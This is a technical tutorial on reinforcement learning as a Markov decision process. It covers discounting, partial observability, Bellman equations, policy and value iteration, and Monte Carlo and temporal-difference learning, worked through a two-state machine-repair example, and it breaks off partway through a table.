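# Reinforcement learning as a Markov decision process: value functions, policies and function approximation

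## States, actions, rewards and policies

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from rewards. The program makes a choice, the world responds, and the program receives a reward, which is a number that grades the result. Over many rounds, it shifts towards choices that bring higher rewards. Supervised learning, the more familiar branch, uses examples with the right answer attached, whereas a reward grades only what the program did. The reward can also come long after the choice that earned it. For example, a chess program that loses on move 60 may have gone wrong on move 22. Reinforcement learning is used for controlling robot arms, playing Go, online advertising and training language models.

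Most of the theory is based on the Markov decision process (MDP), a formal model older than the learning methods that now use it. Richard Bellman worked on optimal control, the problem of steering a system well over time, and in 1957 he introduced the version with separate time steps and random outcomes that became the MDP. In 1960, Ronald Howard introduced policy iteration, a procedure for finding the best way to act in such a model. The MDP is named after the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov, who studied sequences of random events in which the probability of the next event depends only on the present one.

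### The loop of agent and environment

The model divides the world into an agent, which makes the choices, and an environment, which is everything else. Time runs in steps. At step t the agent receives the state Sₜ and picks an action Aₜ. One step later it receives a reward Rₜ₊₁ and finds itself in a new state Sₜ₊₁. A run of the loop therefore leaves behind a string of the form

S₀, A₀, R₁, S₁, A₁, R₂, S₂, A₂, R₃, …

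In the standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) define the environment as everything the agent cannot change at will. A robot's motors and sensors therefore belong to the environment, even though they are part of its body. The calculation of the reward does too, even if it runs on the same chip as the agent, because the reward defines the task and so must be outside the agent's control. The boundary does not depend on what the agent knows, since an agent can fully understand its environment and still fail at the task, as a person can know every rule of Rubik's cube and still fail to solve it.

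Very different problems fit this framework. Sutton and Barto describe a bioreactor, a vat of bacteria that produces a useful chemical. The state consists of temperature readings and the ingredients in the vat, an action is a target temperature and a stirring rate, and the reward is the rate at which the vat produces the chemical. The steps can be successive decisions of any kind and need not be equally spaced in time. States and actions can be long lists of numbers, but the reward is always a single number.

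### The Markov decision process

An MDP is a tuple (S, A, P, R, γ) with these parts:

- S is the set of states.
- A is the set of actions.
- P gives the transition probabilities. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and for each pair of s and a these probabilities add up to 1.
- R gives the rewards. R(s, a) is the average reward for taking action a in state s.
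- γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 by which a reward loses weight for each step of delay.

Sutton and Barto combine P and R into one function, p(s′, r | s, a), the joint probability of the next state and the next reward. The difference matters when rewards are random. Average rewards are enough to calculate a good policy from a known model, but a learning agent observes individual rewards and has to estimate the averages from them.

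A machine that wears out is an example of an MDP small enough to solve by hand. The machine has two states, Good and Worn, and its operator has two actions, run and repair. The discount factor is 0.9.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | run | 10 | Good | 0.8 |
| Good | run | 10 | Worn | 0.2 |
| Good | repair | −5 | Good | 1 |
| Worn | run | 4 | Worn | 1 |
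| Worn | repair | −5 | Good | 1 |

The operator's only hard decision is whether to repair a Worn machine. Without repair, the operator keeps earning 4 a step, since a Worn machine never recovers by itself. The operator can instead pay 5 now to repair it, and then earn 10 a step until it wears out again. The model also allows repairing a Good machine, though this looks pointless.

### Policies

A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing an action in each state. A deterministic policy gives one action for each state, a = π(s), while a stochastic policy gives a probability for each action, π(a | s), and the agent chooses its action at random using those probabilities. The machine has four deterministic policies (two choices in each of two states) and infinitely many stochastic ones, such as "run when Good; when Worn, toss a coin to choose".

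Once the operator has settled on a policy, the future depends only on chance. Under "run when Good, repair when Worn", the machine is Good for five steps out of six in the long run. Six steps therefore give a reward of 50 from running minus 5 for one repair, an average of 7.5 per step. If the operator never repairs the machine, the reward eventually settles at 4 per step.

Sutton and Barto note that some deterministic policy is always optimal if the state contains all the information relevant to predicting the next state and reward. Stochastic policies are still common. An agent that cannot yet predict the results of some actions has to try them to learn what they do, and choosing at random is a simple way to do this. A language model that samples its next word from a probability distribution also follows a stochastic policy.

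### The return and the discount factor

The agent's aim is to maximise the expected return. The return from step t is the sum of the rewards that follow, each multiplied by γ once for every step of delay:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The terms after the first sum to γ times the return from the next step, so the return is Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁. Most methods for computing and learning values depend on this equation.

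Small changes in γ can greatly change the weight of distant rewards. A reward 10 steps away has a weight of 0.35 at γ = 0.9 and 0.90 at γ = 0.99. For a reward 100 steps away, the weights are about 0.00003 and 0.37, so at γ = 0.9 it has practically no effect on the agent's behavior. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts.

Discounting also keeps the return finite when the task never ends. If no reward exceeds 1, the return cannot exceed 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1−γ). This limit is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. The machine's rewards lie between −5 and 10, so with γ = 0.9 its return lies between −50 and 100 under any policy, and an estimate of 150 must be wrong.

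Murphy (2025), in the survey *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the discount factor two roles, ensuring this finiteness and making the agent prefer earlier rewards. With γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17. Murphy also interprets 1−γ as the probability that the process ends at the next step, which makes γ less arbitrary. On that reading, the factory has a one-in-ten chance of closing after every step, and the machine's operator can expect about ten steps in all.

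Changing γ can change which action is better. Over the next four steps, running a Worn machine brings rewards of 4, 4, 4 and 4. Repairing it first brings −5, 10, 10 and 10 if the machine stays Good long enough, which has a probability of 0.64. At γ = 0.9, the repair sequence is worth 19.39 and running on is worth 13.76. At γ = 0.5, they are worth 3.75 and 7.5. γ is therefore part of the task, and people who use different values of it can choose different actions even if they agree on every row of the table. Because the rewards also depend on chance, the definition uses the *expected* return, which judges a policy by its average over all possible outcomes.

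Playing chess and finding a way through a maze are episodic tasks. Each episode ends in a terminal state, after which the agent starts again. Running the machine is a continuing task, which has no end. The same formula covers both kinds of task if the terminal state leads only to itself and gives zero reward, because the added zeros don't change the sum. In episodic tasks γ can equal 1, because each episode ends. For continuing tasks, some researchers use the average reward per step instead of discounting. In the previous calculation, these averages were 7.5 and 4.

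The definition of the return and the choice of rewards must suit each other. Sutton and Barto pose an exercise about a robot that gets +1 for escaping from a maze and 0 at all other times, with no discounting, and does not improve with training. Every escape has a return of 1, whether it takes ten steps or ten thousand, so escaping faster does not increase the return. A reward of −1 for each step inside the maze fixes this, and so does any γ below 1.

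### The Markov property

The state carries a heavy load in this model. The transition probabilities depend on the present state and action and on nothing earlier, which is the Markov property:

Pr(Sₜ₊₁ = s′, Rₜ₊₁ = r | Sₜ, Aₜ, Sₜ₋₁, Aₜ₋₁, …, S₀, A₀) = Pr(Sₜ₊₁ = s′, Rₜ₊₁ = r | Sₜ, Aₜ)

Sutton and Barto advise reading this as a restriction on the state rather than on the world. The state must include everything about the past that affects the future. Suppose that a freshly repaired machine wore out with probability 0.1 and one with several runs behind it with probability 0.4. "Good" would then no longer be a Markov state, because the probability of wearing out would depend on how long the machine had been Good. Adding a count of the runs since the last repair to the state would restore the Markov property.

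The usual example of the Markov property failing comes from video games. Researchers have long tested agents on games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s, where the agent sees only the screen, as a player would. *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015) uses the example of Pong, a game of electronic table tennis. One frame shows where the ball and the paddles are, but not which way the ball is going, which a player must know to place the paddle. Two situations that call for opposite moves can therefore produce the same frame. The console's 128 bytes of memory hold the full state of the game, but the agent has no access to them and receives only the screen image, which is called an observation.

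The simplest remedy is to stack frames, treating the last few screens together as the state. Two pictures of a ball give its direction and speed. Usually, the program shrinks each screen to a greyscale image of 84 × 84 pixels, chooses an action only at every fourth frame and repeats it in between. It then passes the four latest images to the network as one block of 84 × 84 × 4 numbers. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) says such a block spans 16 game frames, about a quarter of a second of play. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) still uses frame stacking.

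Hausknecht and Stone looked through the 49 games of an influential earlier study and could not find one that remained partially observable when four frames were stacked. This is their judgement of the games, and it has limits. *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning* (2015) observes that the games are deterministic, so the *entire* history determines the next screen. Using only four frames assumes that the rest of the history does not matter. For one phase of training on the game Montezuma's Revenge, *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* adds a fifth image, the screen at the moment of the last reward, which may lie far outside the four-frame window. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* deliberately makes the games random by replacing the agent's chosen action with the previous one with probability 0.25. The previous action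 then influences what happens next, so strictly speaking it belongs in the state too.

The current observation can leave out necessary history in board games as well as in video. A Go board is fully visible, but the rules forbid certain repetitions of earlier positions, so the current board alone does not determine which moves are legal. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind trained purely by self-play, therefore took as input the current board and the seven before it, along with a marker for whose turn it was.

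### Acting on partial observations

The other remedy is to include in the model the fact that the agent does not see the state. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) adds to the MDP a set of possible observations Ω and a rule O that gives the probability of each observation in each state. The hidden state still has the Markov property, but the agent sees only the observations, so it has to choose actions based on its history, meaning all the observations and actions so far.

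A history always works as a state, since it leaves out nothing the agent could know. But it is nearly useless as one because it grows with every step and never occurs twice, so an agent could not apply what it had learned from one history to another. Sutton and Barto therefore look for a summary of the history. They require that if two histories have the same summary, each possible next observation must have exactly the same probability after both, whatever the action.

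For a POMDP with known probabilities, the belief state is such a summary. It gives the probability of each hidden state given everything the agent has seen. Suppose that the machine's operator cannot inspect it and learns the takings only at the end of the month. Right after a repair, the probability that the machine is Good is 1. It falls to 0.8 after one run, 0.64 after two and 0.51 after three, and a repair sets it back to 1. This probability is a Markov state, and the operator's best rule is a function of it. The belief state is easy to track with two hidden states, but for problems of realistic size Murphy calls the exact solution "wildly intractable". Learning the probabilities is also hard.

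In practice, researchers often use a recurrent neural network to summarize past observations. The network keeps a set of internal numbers and updates them with each new observation. Hausknecht and Stone tried this with a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that scores each possible move based on the screen image. They replaced one of its layers with a recurrent one and gave it a single frame at a time. To make the test harder, they invented Flickering Pong, in which each screen goes blank with probability 0.5. The recurrent network learned to play well, even though a single frame can't show velocity and about half the frames were blank.

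On nine ordinary Atari games the two designs scored about even on average, but individual games differed widely. The recurrent network scored 2,875 on Frostbite against the fixed-window network's 519, and 3,269 on Beam Rider against 6,923. The difference was clearer when the experimenters trained both networks on normal screens and then made the screens flicker. Both lost much of their score, but the recurrent network lost less. Nine games give little basis for a general ranking, but the result fits what one would expect, because a fixed window excludes anything older than the window, while a recurrent memory has no fixed cutoff. Murphy also stresses this limit of fixed windows, and adds that a recurrent network has no explicit measure of its own uncertainty. It therefore will not usually take an action just to gain information, as an operator might by stopping the machine to look inside.

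### What the model takes for granted

Using an MDP assumes that one number per step can express what the designer wants. Sutton and Barto call this the reward hypothesis and credit it to the computer scientist Michael Littman. Murphy remarks that whether it is true depends on what one means by goals and purposes. Some goals do not fit a reward for single steps. In the video game Minecraft, for instance, one can hardly tell from a single moment whether a player has followed an instruction to shear a sheep for its wool, so researchers have used a reward based on a stretch of recent frames instead. A more common problem is that the designer chooses the wrong reward. A chess program that earns points for capturing pieces may capture pieces and lose the game. In the machine's table, changing the reward for running when Worn from 4 to 9 would make "never repair" the best policy, because it would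 earn 9 a step, compared with 7.5 from running and repairing.

The model also assumes that the environment's P and R do not change from one step to the next or between training and use. If a new supplier's parts made the machine wear out with probability 0.7 instead of 0.2, the cycle of running and repairing would bring 3.8 a step, less than the 4 from leaving the machine Worn, so the old policy would no longer be the best. An opponent who adapts to the agent also breaks this assumption. So does a video game that generates a new level for every episode, because each level is in effect a different MDP. Murphy distinguishes coping with new levels from coping with new states in a familiar level.

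The model's last assumption is that the agent observes the true state. An observation can be incomplete, as a single frame of Pong is, or it can be false. If a machine's gauge is stuck at "Good", its operator will never repair it and will earn 4 a step despite following the best policy exactly.

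## Value functions and how to compute them when the model is known

An operator with a working gauge and the full table of rewards and probabilities can calculate how much each state is worth and which action is worth more in it, without finding out anything more about the machine. Bellman coined the term dynamic programming for methods that do this calculation from a known model. Sutton and Barto treat these methods as the foundation for the rest of their textbook, because methods that learn from experience aim at the same result with less computation and without the model.

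### Values under a fixed policy

The state value Vπ(s) is the expected return when an agent starts in state s and follows policy π. The action value Qπ(s, a) is the expected return when the agent starts in s, takes action a, and then follows π.

Taking the expected value of both sides of Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁ gives the Bellman equation in two lines:

Vπ(s) = E[Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁ | Sₜ = s]

Vπ(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) [R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) Vπ(s′)]

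The second line relies on the Markov property, which makes the expected return from s′ simply Vπ(s′). The outer sum averages over the actions the policy may choose, and the inner sum averages over the states that may follow. For action values the first action is fixed, so the outer sum disappears:

Qπ(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) Vπ(s′)

Under the policy "always run", with γ = 0.9 as before, a Worn machine stays Worn and earns 4 a step, so V(Worn) = 4 + 0.9 × V(Worn), which gives V(Worn) = 40. A Good machine earns 10 and then stays Good with probability 0.8, so V(Good) = 10 + 0.9 × (0.8 × V(Good) + 0.2 × 40), which gives V(Good) = 61.43. Each value is defined as the average discounted total over endless random sequences of rewards, but the Bellman equation lets us compute it by solving simple linear equations.

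The same approach works for any finite MDP. With n states, there are n linear equations in n unknowns. Murphy writes them as v = r + γTv, where v lists the values, and r and T contain the average rewards and transition probabilities under the policy. The solution is v = (I − γT)⁻¹r.

### The best policy and its values

One policy is at least as good as another if its value is at least as high in every state. The table gives the values of the machine's four deterministic policies and one stochastic policy.

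| When Good | When Worn | V(Good) | V(Worn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| run | run | 61.43 | 40.00 |
| run | repair | 77.12 | 64.41 |
| repair | run | −50.00 | 40.00 |
| repair | repair | −50.00 | −50.00 |
| run | toss a coin | 74.11 | 59.73 |

"Run when Good, repair when Worn" has the highest value in both states. It isn't obvious that every MDP has such a winner, because one policy might be best from some starting states and a different policy from others. The proof that a winner always exists comes below. For now, let V*(s) be the highest value that any policy achieves from state s, and let Q*(s, a) be the highest value that any policy achieves after taking action a there. These optimal values satisfy the Bellman optimality equations, which have a maximum in place of the average over the policy's actions:

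V*(s) = maxₐ [R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′)]

Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) maxₐ′ Q*(s′, a′)

For the machine, Q* consists of four numbers. The last column gives the action gap, the difference in value between the best and the second-best action in a state.

| State | Q* of run | Q* of repair | Action gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 77.12 | 64.41 | 12.71 |
| Worn | 61.97 | 64.41 | 2.44 |

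The two repair entries are equal because a repair costs 5 and leads to a Good machine in either case. The gap for a Worn machine is only 2.44 out of about 64, which is what the operator loses by running it once more before repairing it. Never repairing it loses 24.41.

A greedy agent always picks the action that scores highest on some measure. An operator who looks only at immediate reward would never repair a Worn machine, because running it earns 4 and repairing it earns −5. An operator who is greedy on Q* avoids this mistake, because Q*(Worn, repair) includes the rewards that follow the repair. In the Worn state, Q* is 64.41 for repairing and 61.97 for running, so the operator repairs.

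This comparison requires no knowledge of how the machine works, so an operator who has Q* can act optimally without the table of probabilities. An operator who has only V* still needs the model. Knowing that a Good machine is worth 77.12 and a Worn one 64.41, the operator has to calculate 4 + 0.9 × 64.41 for running and −5 + 0.9 × 77.12 for repairing, and both sums use the rewards and the probabilities. *A Tutorial Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also notes that the optimal state values do not by themselves give an optimal policy. Sutton and Barto describe Q* as storing the results of every one-step lookahead. Q* requires more numbers than V*, one for each pair of state and action instead of one for each state. Its advantage over V* is greatest for an agent that has to learn without a model.

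### Why there is exactly one solution

The maximum makes the optimality equations nonlinear, so the matrix formula for a fixed policy no longer applies. A nonlinear system can have several solutions or none, but this one has exactly one. The same property that guarantees this also ensures that a simple iterative procedure finds the solution.

Treat the right-hand side of the equation for Q* as an operation T, the Bellman optimality operator. It takes any table of action values Q, right or wrong, and returns a new table:

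(TQ)(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

A solution of the optimality equation is a fixed point of T, meaning a table that T leaves unchanged. For any two tables Q₁ and Q₂, let d be the largest difference between corresponding entries.

1. In each state, the maxima of the two tables differ by at most d. If Q₁ has the larger maximum, then Q₂ has an entry for the same action that is at most d lower, so its own maximum is at most d lower too.
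2. Averaging over next states cannot increase this difference, because an average of numbers no larger than d is no larger than d.
3. Both tables receive the same reward R(s, a), which cancels when one subtracts them.
4. Multiplying by γ leaves a difference of at most γd.

Applying T to any two tables therefore shrinks the largest difference between them to at most γ times its previous size, which makes T a contraction. Eric Denardo based a treatment of dynamic programming on this property in 1967, and *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still starts from it, both for T and for the corresponding operator of a fixed policy.

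T leaves at most one table unchanged, because the largest difference d between two such tables would have to satisfy d ≤ γd, which is possible for γ below 1 only if d is zero. Such a table exists because, when T is applied repeatedly to any starting table, each change is at most γ times the previous one, so the tables converge to a limit that T leaves unchanged. This is the Banach fixed-point theorem, which *Fixed Points of the Set-Based Bellman Operator* (2020) applies to the equation for state values. The argument needs γ < 1. With γ = 1, the value of a Worn machine would have to be at least 4 more than itself, which is impossible for a finite number.

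The fixed point of T gives the expected returns of an actual policy, the deterministic one that is greedy on the fixed point. Averaging over this policy's actions picks out the maximum, so the fixed point also satisfies the policy's own Bellman equation. The only solution to that equation is the policy's true action values, so the fixed point must equal them. No other policy can achieve higher values, because an average over actions never exceeds the maximum. If we replace the maximum in T with another policy's average and apply the new operator repeatedly to the fixed point, no entry ever rises, and the table converges to that policy's action values. Every finite discounted MDP therefore has a deterministic policy that is optimal in every state. Several policies can be optimal, and they all share the same V* and Q*.

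### Policy iteration

The table of the machine's policies took five separate calculations, but larger problems soon have too many policies to try them all. In one of Sutton and Barto's examples, Jack runs two car rental branches, each with room for 20 cars. He earns $10 for each car he rents out, and overnight he can move up to five cars from one branch to the other at $2 each. The number of cars at each branch in the evening makes 441 states, and there are 11 possible transfers, from five cars one way to five the other. The number of deterministic policies is at most 11⁴⁴¹, which has 460 digits, and it is still far too large to try every policy even after excluding transfers that are impossible when a branch is nearly empty.

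Policy iteration finds the best policy without trying every policy. The evaluation step solves the linear equations for the current policy's values. The improvement step then switches, in each state, to the action with the highest action value under that policy. The two steps repeat until the improvement step changes nothing.

Starting the machine from "always run", the evaluation step gives V(Good) = 61.43 and V(Worn) = 40. For a Worn machine, repairing is then worth −5 + 0.9 × 61.43 = 50.29, which is more than 40, so the policy for Worn changes to repair. For a Good machine, repairing is also worth 50.29, less than the 61.43 from running, so nothing changes there. Evaluating the new policy means solving two equations:

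V(Good) = 10 + 0.9 × (0.8 × V(Good) + 0.2 × V(Worn))

V(Worn) = −5 + 0.9 × V(Good)

The result is V(Good) = 77.12 and V(Worn) = 64.41. Running a Worn machine is now worth 4 + 0.9 × 64.41 = 61.97, and repairing a Good one is worth 64.41. Neither value is higher than that of the current action in the same state, so the procedure stops at the optimal policy after evaluating two policies.

The figure of 50.29 is the value of repairing *once* and never again. The operator adopts repair as a permanent rule because of that figure, and the rule's true value is 64.41. The policy improvement theorem guarantees that such a switch never makes the policy worse. Suppose that in every state, following the new policy for one step and the old one afterwards is at least as good as following the old one throughout. Then following the new policy for two steps is at least as good as following it for one, by the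 same comparison made one step later, and so on for any number of steps. In the limit, the agent always follows the new policy, whose value is at least as high as the old policy's in every state.

The theorem also explains why the procedure can safely stop when no switch helps in any state. The current policy's values then satisfy the optimality equation, which only the optimal values do. Each earlier round strictly improves the policy, so the procedure never returns to a previous one, and it must eventually stop because there are only finitely many policies. It usually needs very few rounds. In Jack's problem, it took four improvements to get from "never move any cars" to an optimal policy.

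### Value iteration

Solving a system of equations in every round is expensive when there are many states. Value iteration avoids this by turning the optimality equation itself into an update rule. It starts with arbitrary estimates, often zeros, and recalculates them all from the previous ones:

Vₖ₊₁(s) = maxₐ [R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) Vₖ(s′)]

A sweep is one pass through all the states. By the contraction argument, the largest error after k sweeps is at most γᵏ times the largest initial error. The table compares this bound with the actual errors for the machine when all value estimates start at zero.

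| Sweep | V(Good) | V(Worn) | Choice when Worn | Largest error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | | 77.12 | 77.12 |
| 1 | 10.00 | 4.00 | run | 67.12 | 69.41 |
| 2 | 17.92 | 7.60 | run | 59.20 | 62.47 |
| 3 | 24.27 | 11.13 | repair | 53.28 | 56.22 |
| 4 | 29.48 | 16.84 | repair | 47.64 | 50.60 |
| 5 | 34.26 | 21.53 | repair | 42.88 | 45.54 |
| 10 | 51.81 | 39.10 | repair | 25.31 | 26.89 |

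The bound is close here, guaranteeing an error below 1 after 42 sweeps when the error actually falls below 1 after 41. The choice of action is correct much sooner. On the third sweep, the preferred action for a Worn machine changes from run to repair and never changes back, although the estimated value of that state is then 11.13 and its true value is 64.41.

When value iteration starts from zero, Vₖ is the best expected return for an operator with only k steps left. With one step left, a repair earns nothing back, and with two it still doesn't pay for itself, but with three it does. These estimates are too low because they leave out everything the machine earns after those k steps, but three steps of earnings are enough to show that a repair is worthwhile.

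Running a Worn machine is worth 4 + 0.9 × V(Worn), and repairing it is worth −5 + 0.9 × V(Good), so repairing is better exactly when V(Good) exceeds V(Worn) by more than 10. The difference between the estimates is 6 after the first sweep and 10.32 after the second, so repair becomes the better action in the third sweep. Any error common to both estimates cancels out of this comparison.

*Beyond the Bellman Fixed Point* (Lee, 2026) builds a general theory on this cancellation. Adding the same constant to every entry of Q* leaves the order of the actions unchanged in every state. Lee proves that once the estimates are within half the smallest action gap of Q* plus *some* constant, the greedy policy is optimal and remains so on all later sweeps. Errors that small cannot make two actions swap places. On the machine's third sweep, the four action values are too low by between 51.13 and 53.28.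 Subtracting 52.20 from each of these errors leaves at most 1.08, which is less than half the smallest gap of 2.44. On the second sweep, the same calculation leaves 3.02, which is too large to meet the condition.

Lee also shows that this leftover error can shrink faster than γ per sweep, as it does for the machine. From the third sweep on, the next error for Worn is 0.9 times the current error for Good, and the next error for Good is 0.9 times a mixture of the current errors, 80% Good and 20% Worn. The difference between the two errors therefore shrinks to 18% of its size with each sweep, from 0.43 to 0.08 to 0.01, while the shared error shrinks only to 90%. Lee's general guarantee of a faster rate does not cover this machine, because it has to hold for every policy that value iteration might pass through. One such policy is "repair when Good, run when Worn", under which a Good machine stays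 Good and a Worn one stays Worn, so the two errors never mix. Value iteration does not pass through this policy when it starts from zero.

The operator cannot decide from this when to stop, because the sizes of the action gaps are unknown without Q*. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), in *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey*, give a stopping rule that uses only quantities the operator can observe. If no estimate changes by as much as ε between two successive sweeps, the greedy policy falls short of the optimal values by at most 2εγ/(1−γ), which is 18ε at γ = 0.9. For the machine, the rule first guarantees a loss of at most 1 after sweep 48, when the policy has already been optimal for 45 sweeps. They add that in practice the greedy policy is often optimal long before the values have converged.

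Value iteration amounts to policy iteration with the evaluation step cut to a single sweep. Intermediate versions are also possible, such as five sweeps of evaluation for each improvement. Sutton and Barto illustrate how little evaluation may be necessary with an agent on a 4 × 4 grid that receives a reward of −1 for every move until it reaches one of two opposite corners. The agent's current policy is to move at random, and the true values of that policy range from −14 to −22. After three sweeps of evaluation the estimates are only between −2.4 and −3.0, but acting greedily on them already takes the agent to a corner by the shortest route.

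A program can overwrite each estimate as soon as it has a new one, which usually speeds up convergence. If the machine's operator updates Good first and immediately uses the new number for Worn, repair has the higher estimated value on the second sweep instead of the third. The program can also update states one at a time, in any order, as long as it keeps returning to all of them. All these variants calculate new estimates from other estimates, which is called bootstrapping. This does no harm with an exact table and a known model.

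### The cost of a solution

One sweep of value iteration sums over all possible next states for each state-action pair, so with |S| states and |A| actions, the number of operations is proportional to |A||S|². The machine example requires eight products, three of which are zero. If each action can lead to only a handful of states, the program can skip the zeros, and the number of operations becomes proportional to |A||S|. An exact evaluation step in policy iteration adds a number of operations proportional to |S|³. In Jack's problem, |A||S|² is about 2.1 million and |S|³ is about 86 million, so one round of policy iteration takes as much computation as dozens of sweeps.

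The number of sweeps value iteration needs depends heavily on γ. Guaranteeing that the largest error falls to a hundredth of its initial size takes 44 sweeps at γ = 0.9 and 459 at γ = 0.99. The number grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1−γ), because information about distant rewards moves back one step per sweep, and more distant rewards matter when γ is close to 1. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that policy iteration obeys the same γᵏ bound, but it often converges much faster than the bound implies. In the machine example, policy iteration reached the exact answer after one change of policy.

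Littman, Dean and Kaelbling (1995), in *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems*, compare policy iteration with value iteration. If both start from the same values, policy iteration is at least as close to the optimal values after the same number of rounds. For a fixed discount factor, policy iteration runs in time polynomial in the size of the problem, provided it improves all the states in each round. A version that changes only one state at a time can take exponentially many rounds.

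Value iteration can be slow to find the best action when two actions are nearly equal in value. Suppose that running a Worn machine earned 6.44 instead of 4. Repairing it would still be slightly better, but value iteration starting from zero would not select repair until the 27th sweep. As the reward approaches 6.4407, where the two actions tie, the number of sweeps needed grows without limit. Policy iteration would still need to evaluate only two policies. *The Value Iteration Algorithm is Not Strongly Polynomial for Discounted Dynamic Programming* (Feinberg and Huang, 2013) uses a simple example to prove that the number of sweeps before an exactly optimal policy appears can grow arbitrarily fast as the number of actions increases.

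This matters less in practice than it sounds. In the near-tie, an operator who wrongly kept running the Worn machine would lose less than 0.01 out of 64.41. *Strong Polynomiality of the Value Iteration Algorithm for Computing Nearly Optimal Policies* (Feinberg and He, 2020) shows that the difficulty disappears if a nearly optimal policy is enough. For a fixed discount factor, reward size and acceptable loss, the number of operations value iteration needs is at most polynomial in the number of state–action pairs.

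Linear programming, a general method for optimising under linear constraints, can also solve MDPs, but Sutton and Barto say it becomes impractical at about a hundredth as many states as dynamic programming does. They say dynamic programming can in practice solve MDPs with millions of states on 2018 computers. Many problems have far more, since the number of states often grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

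## Learning action values from experience

An operator who has just bought the machine does not know that running it wears it out one time in five, or that a repair always works. Dynamic programming needs those numbers. Without them, the operator can only run the machine, repair it, note what happens and estimate Q from the notes. The estimates still aim at the same Q* as before, and the methods in this section all update them in the same way:

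new estimate = old estimate + α × (target − old estimate)

The step size α, a number between 0 and 1, determines how far each experience moves the estimate toward a target. The methods differ mainly in the target they use.

### Averaging whole returns

The most direct target is the return. In Monte Carlo estimation, the agent follows a policy, records the return after each visit to a state and averages the results. If α is 1/k at the k-th visit, the update rule gives the average of the first k returns. To estimate action values, the agent keeps a separate average for each action in each state.

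Sutton and Barto use this method on blackjack, with a player who asks for another card on any total below 20. There are 200 states, defined by the player's total, the dealer's visible card and whether the player has an ace that can count as 11. Dynamic programming would need the probability of every result from each state, which is tedious to work out and easy to get wrong. Simulating the games needs only a shuffled deck, and after 500,000 games the averages are very close to the true values. The computation needed to estimate one state's value this way does not depend on the number of other states.

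A return is an unbiased target because Vπ(s) is defined as the average return from s, but it is also noisy. Under the policy "run when Good, repair when Worn", returns from a Good machine average 77.12 with a standard deviation of 9.74, since some machines wear out after one run and others last for ten. The average of 100 separate returns is therefore typically off by about 1, which matters when the action gap for a Worn machine is only 2.44.

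The agent also has to wait for the return. In blackjack that takes a few seconds, but the machine never stops, so its full return never arrives. Its operator could cut the sum off after 50 steps, when the remaining rewards can change it by at most about 0.5, but would still have to wait 50 steps to learn anything from a decision.

### Learning from the next estimate

Temporal-difference (TD) learning removes the wait. The return satisfies Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁, so the agent can observe the first reward and use its present estimate V(Sₜ₊₁) in place of the rest:

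V(Sₜ) ← V(Sₜ) + α[Rₜ₊₁ + γV(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ)]

The quantity in square brackets is the TD error. Like value iteration, this update bootstraps, but it uses the observed next state instead of averaging over all possible next states, so it needs no transition probabilities.

Sutton and Barto illustrate the difference between Monte Carlo and TD learning with a drive home from work. The driver leaves the office expecting a 30-minute trip. Rain raises the forecast to 40 minutes, a quick stretch of highway lowers it to 35, a slow truck raises it to 40 again, and the driver enters the home street expecting 43, which turns out to be right. Monte Carlo learning moves every forecast towards 43 once the driver is home. TD learning moves each forecast towards the next one as soon as the driver makes the new forecast. The successive changes of +10, −5, +5, +3 and 0 add up to 13, the full error of the first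 forecast. In general, if the estimates stay fixed during the episode, the Monte Carlo error is the discounted sum of the TD errors.

The two methods can also produce different estimates from the same data. In another of their examples, eight episodes involve two states, A and B. One episode starts in A, moves to B with reward 0 and ends with reward 0. The other seven start in B and end immediately, six with reward 1 and one with reward 0. Both methods give B a value of 0.75, because six of its eight visits earned 1. Monte Carlo estimation gives A a value of 0, the only return observed from A. TD learning, repeated on these eight episodes until the estimates settle, gives A a value of 0.75, because A led to B, whose value is 0.75.

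The Monte Carlo answer fits the recorded returns perfectly, but the TD answer is likely to predict future returns better. The TD answer is the exact value of A under the model that best fits the data, in which A always leads to B. This advantage depends on the Markov property. If episodes that passed through A always ended with a reward of 0, B would not be a Markov state, and the Monte Carlo answer for A would be correct.

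For a fixed policy and a table of values, TD learning converges to the true values if the step sizes shrink suitably. In practice, it usually converges faster than Monte Carlo estimation on stochastic tasks, though nobody has proved that it is faster in general. In Sutton and Barto's test on a five-state random walk, TD learning had the lower error throughout.

### Between one step and the whole return

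An agent can also wait for n rewards before it uses an estimate. The n-step return is

Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹Rₜ₊ₙ + γⁿV(Sₜ₊ₙ)

With n = 1 this is the TD target, and if n reaches the end of the episode it is the full return. A larger n reduces bias, because the estimate at the end gets less weight, and usually increases variance, because more random events affect the sum. The table shows both effects for a Good machine under "run when Good, repair when Worn". The bias column assumes all value estimates are zero, and the last column assumes they are correct.

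| Steps n | Bias with all estimates at zero | Standard deviation with correct estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −67.12 | 4.58 |
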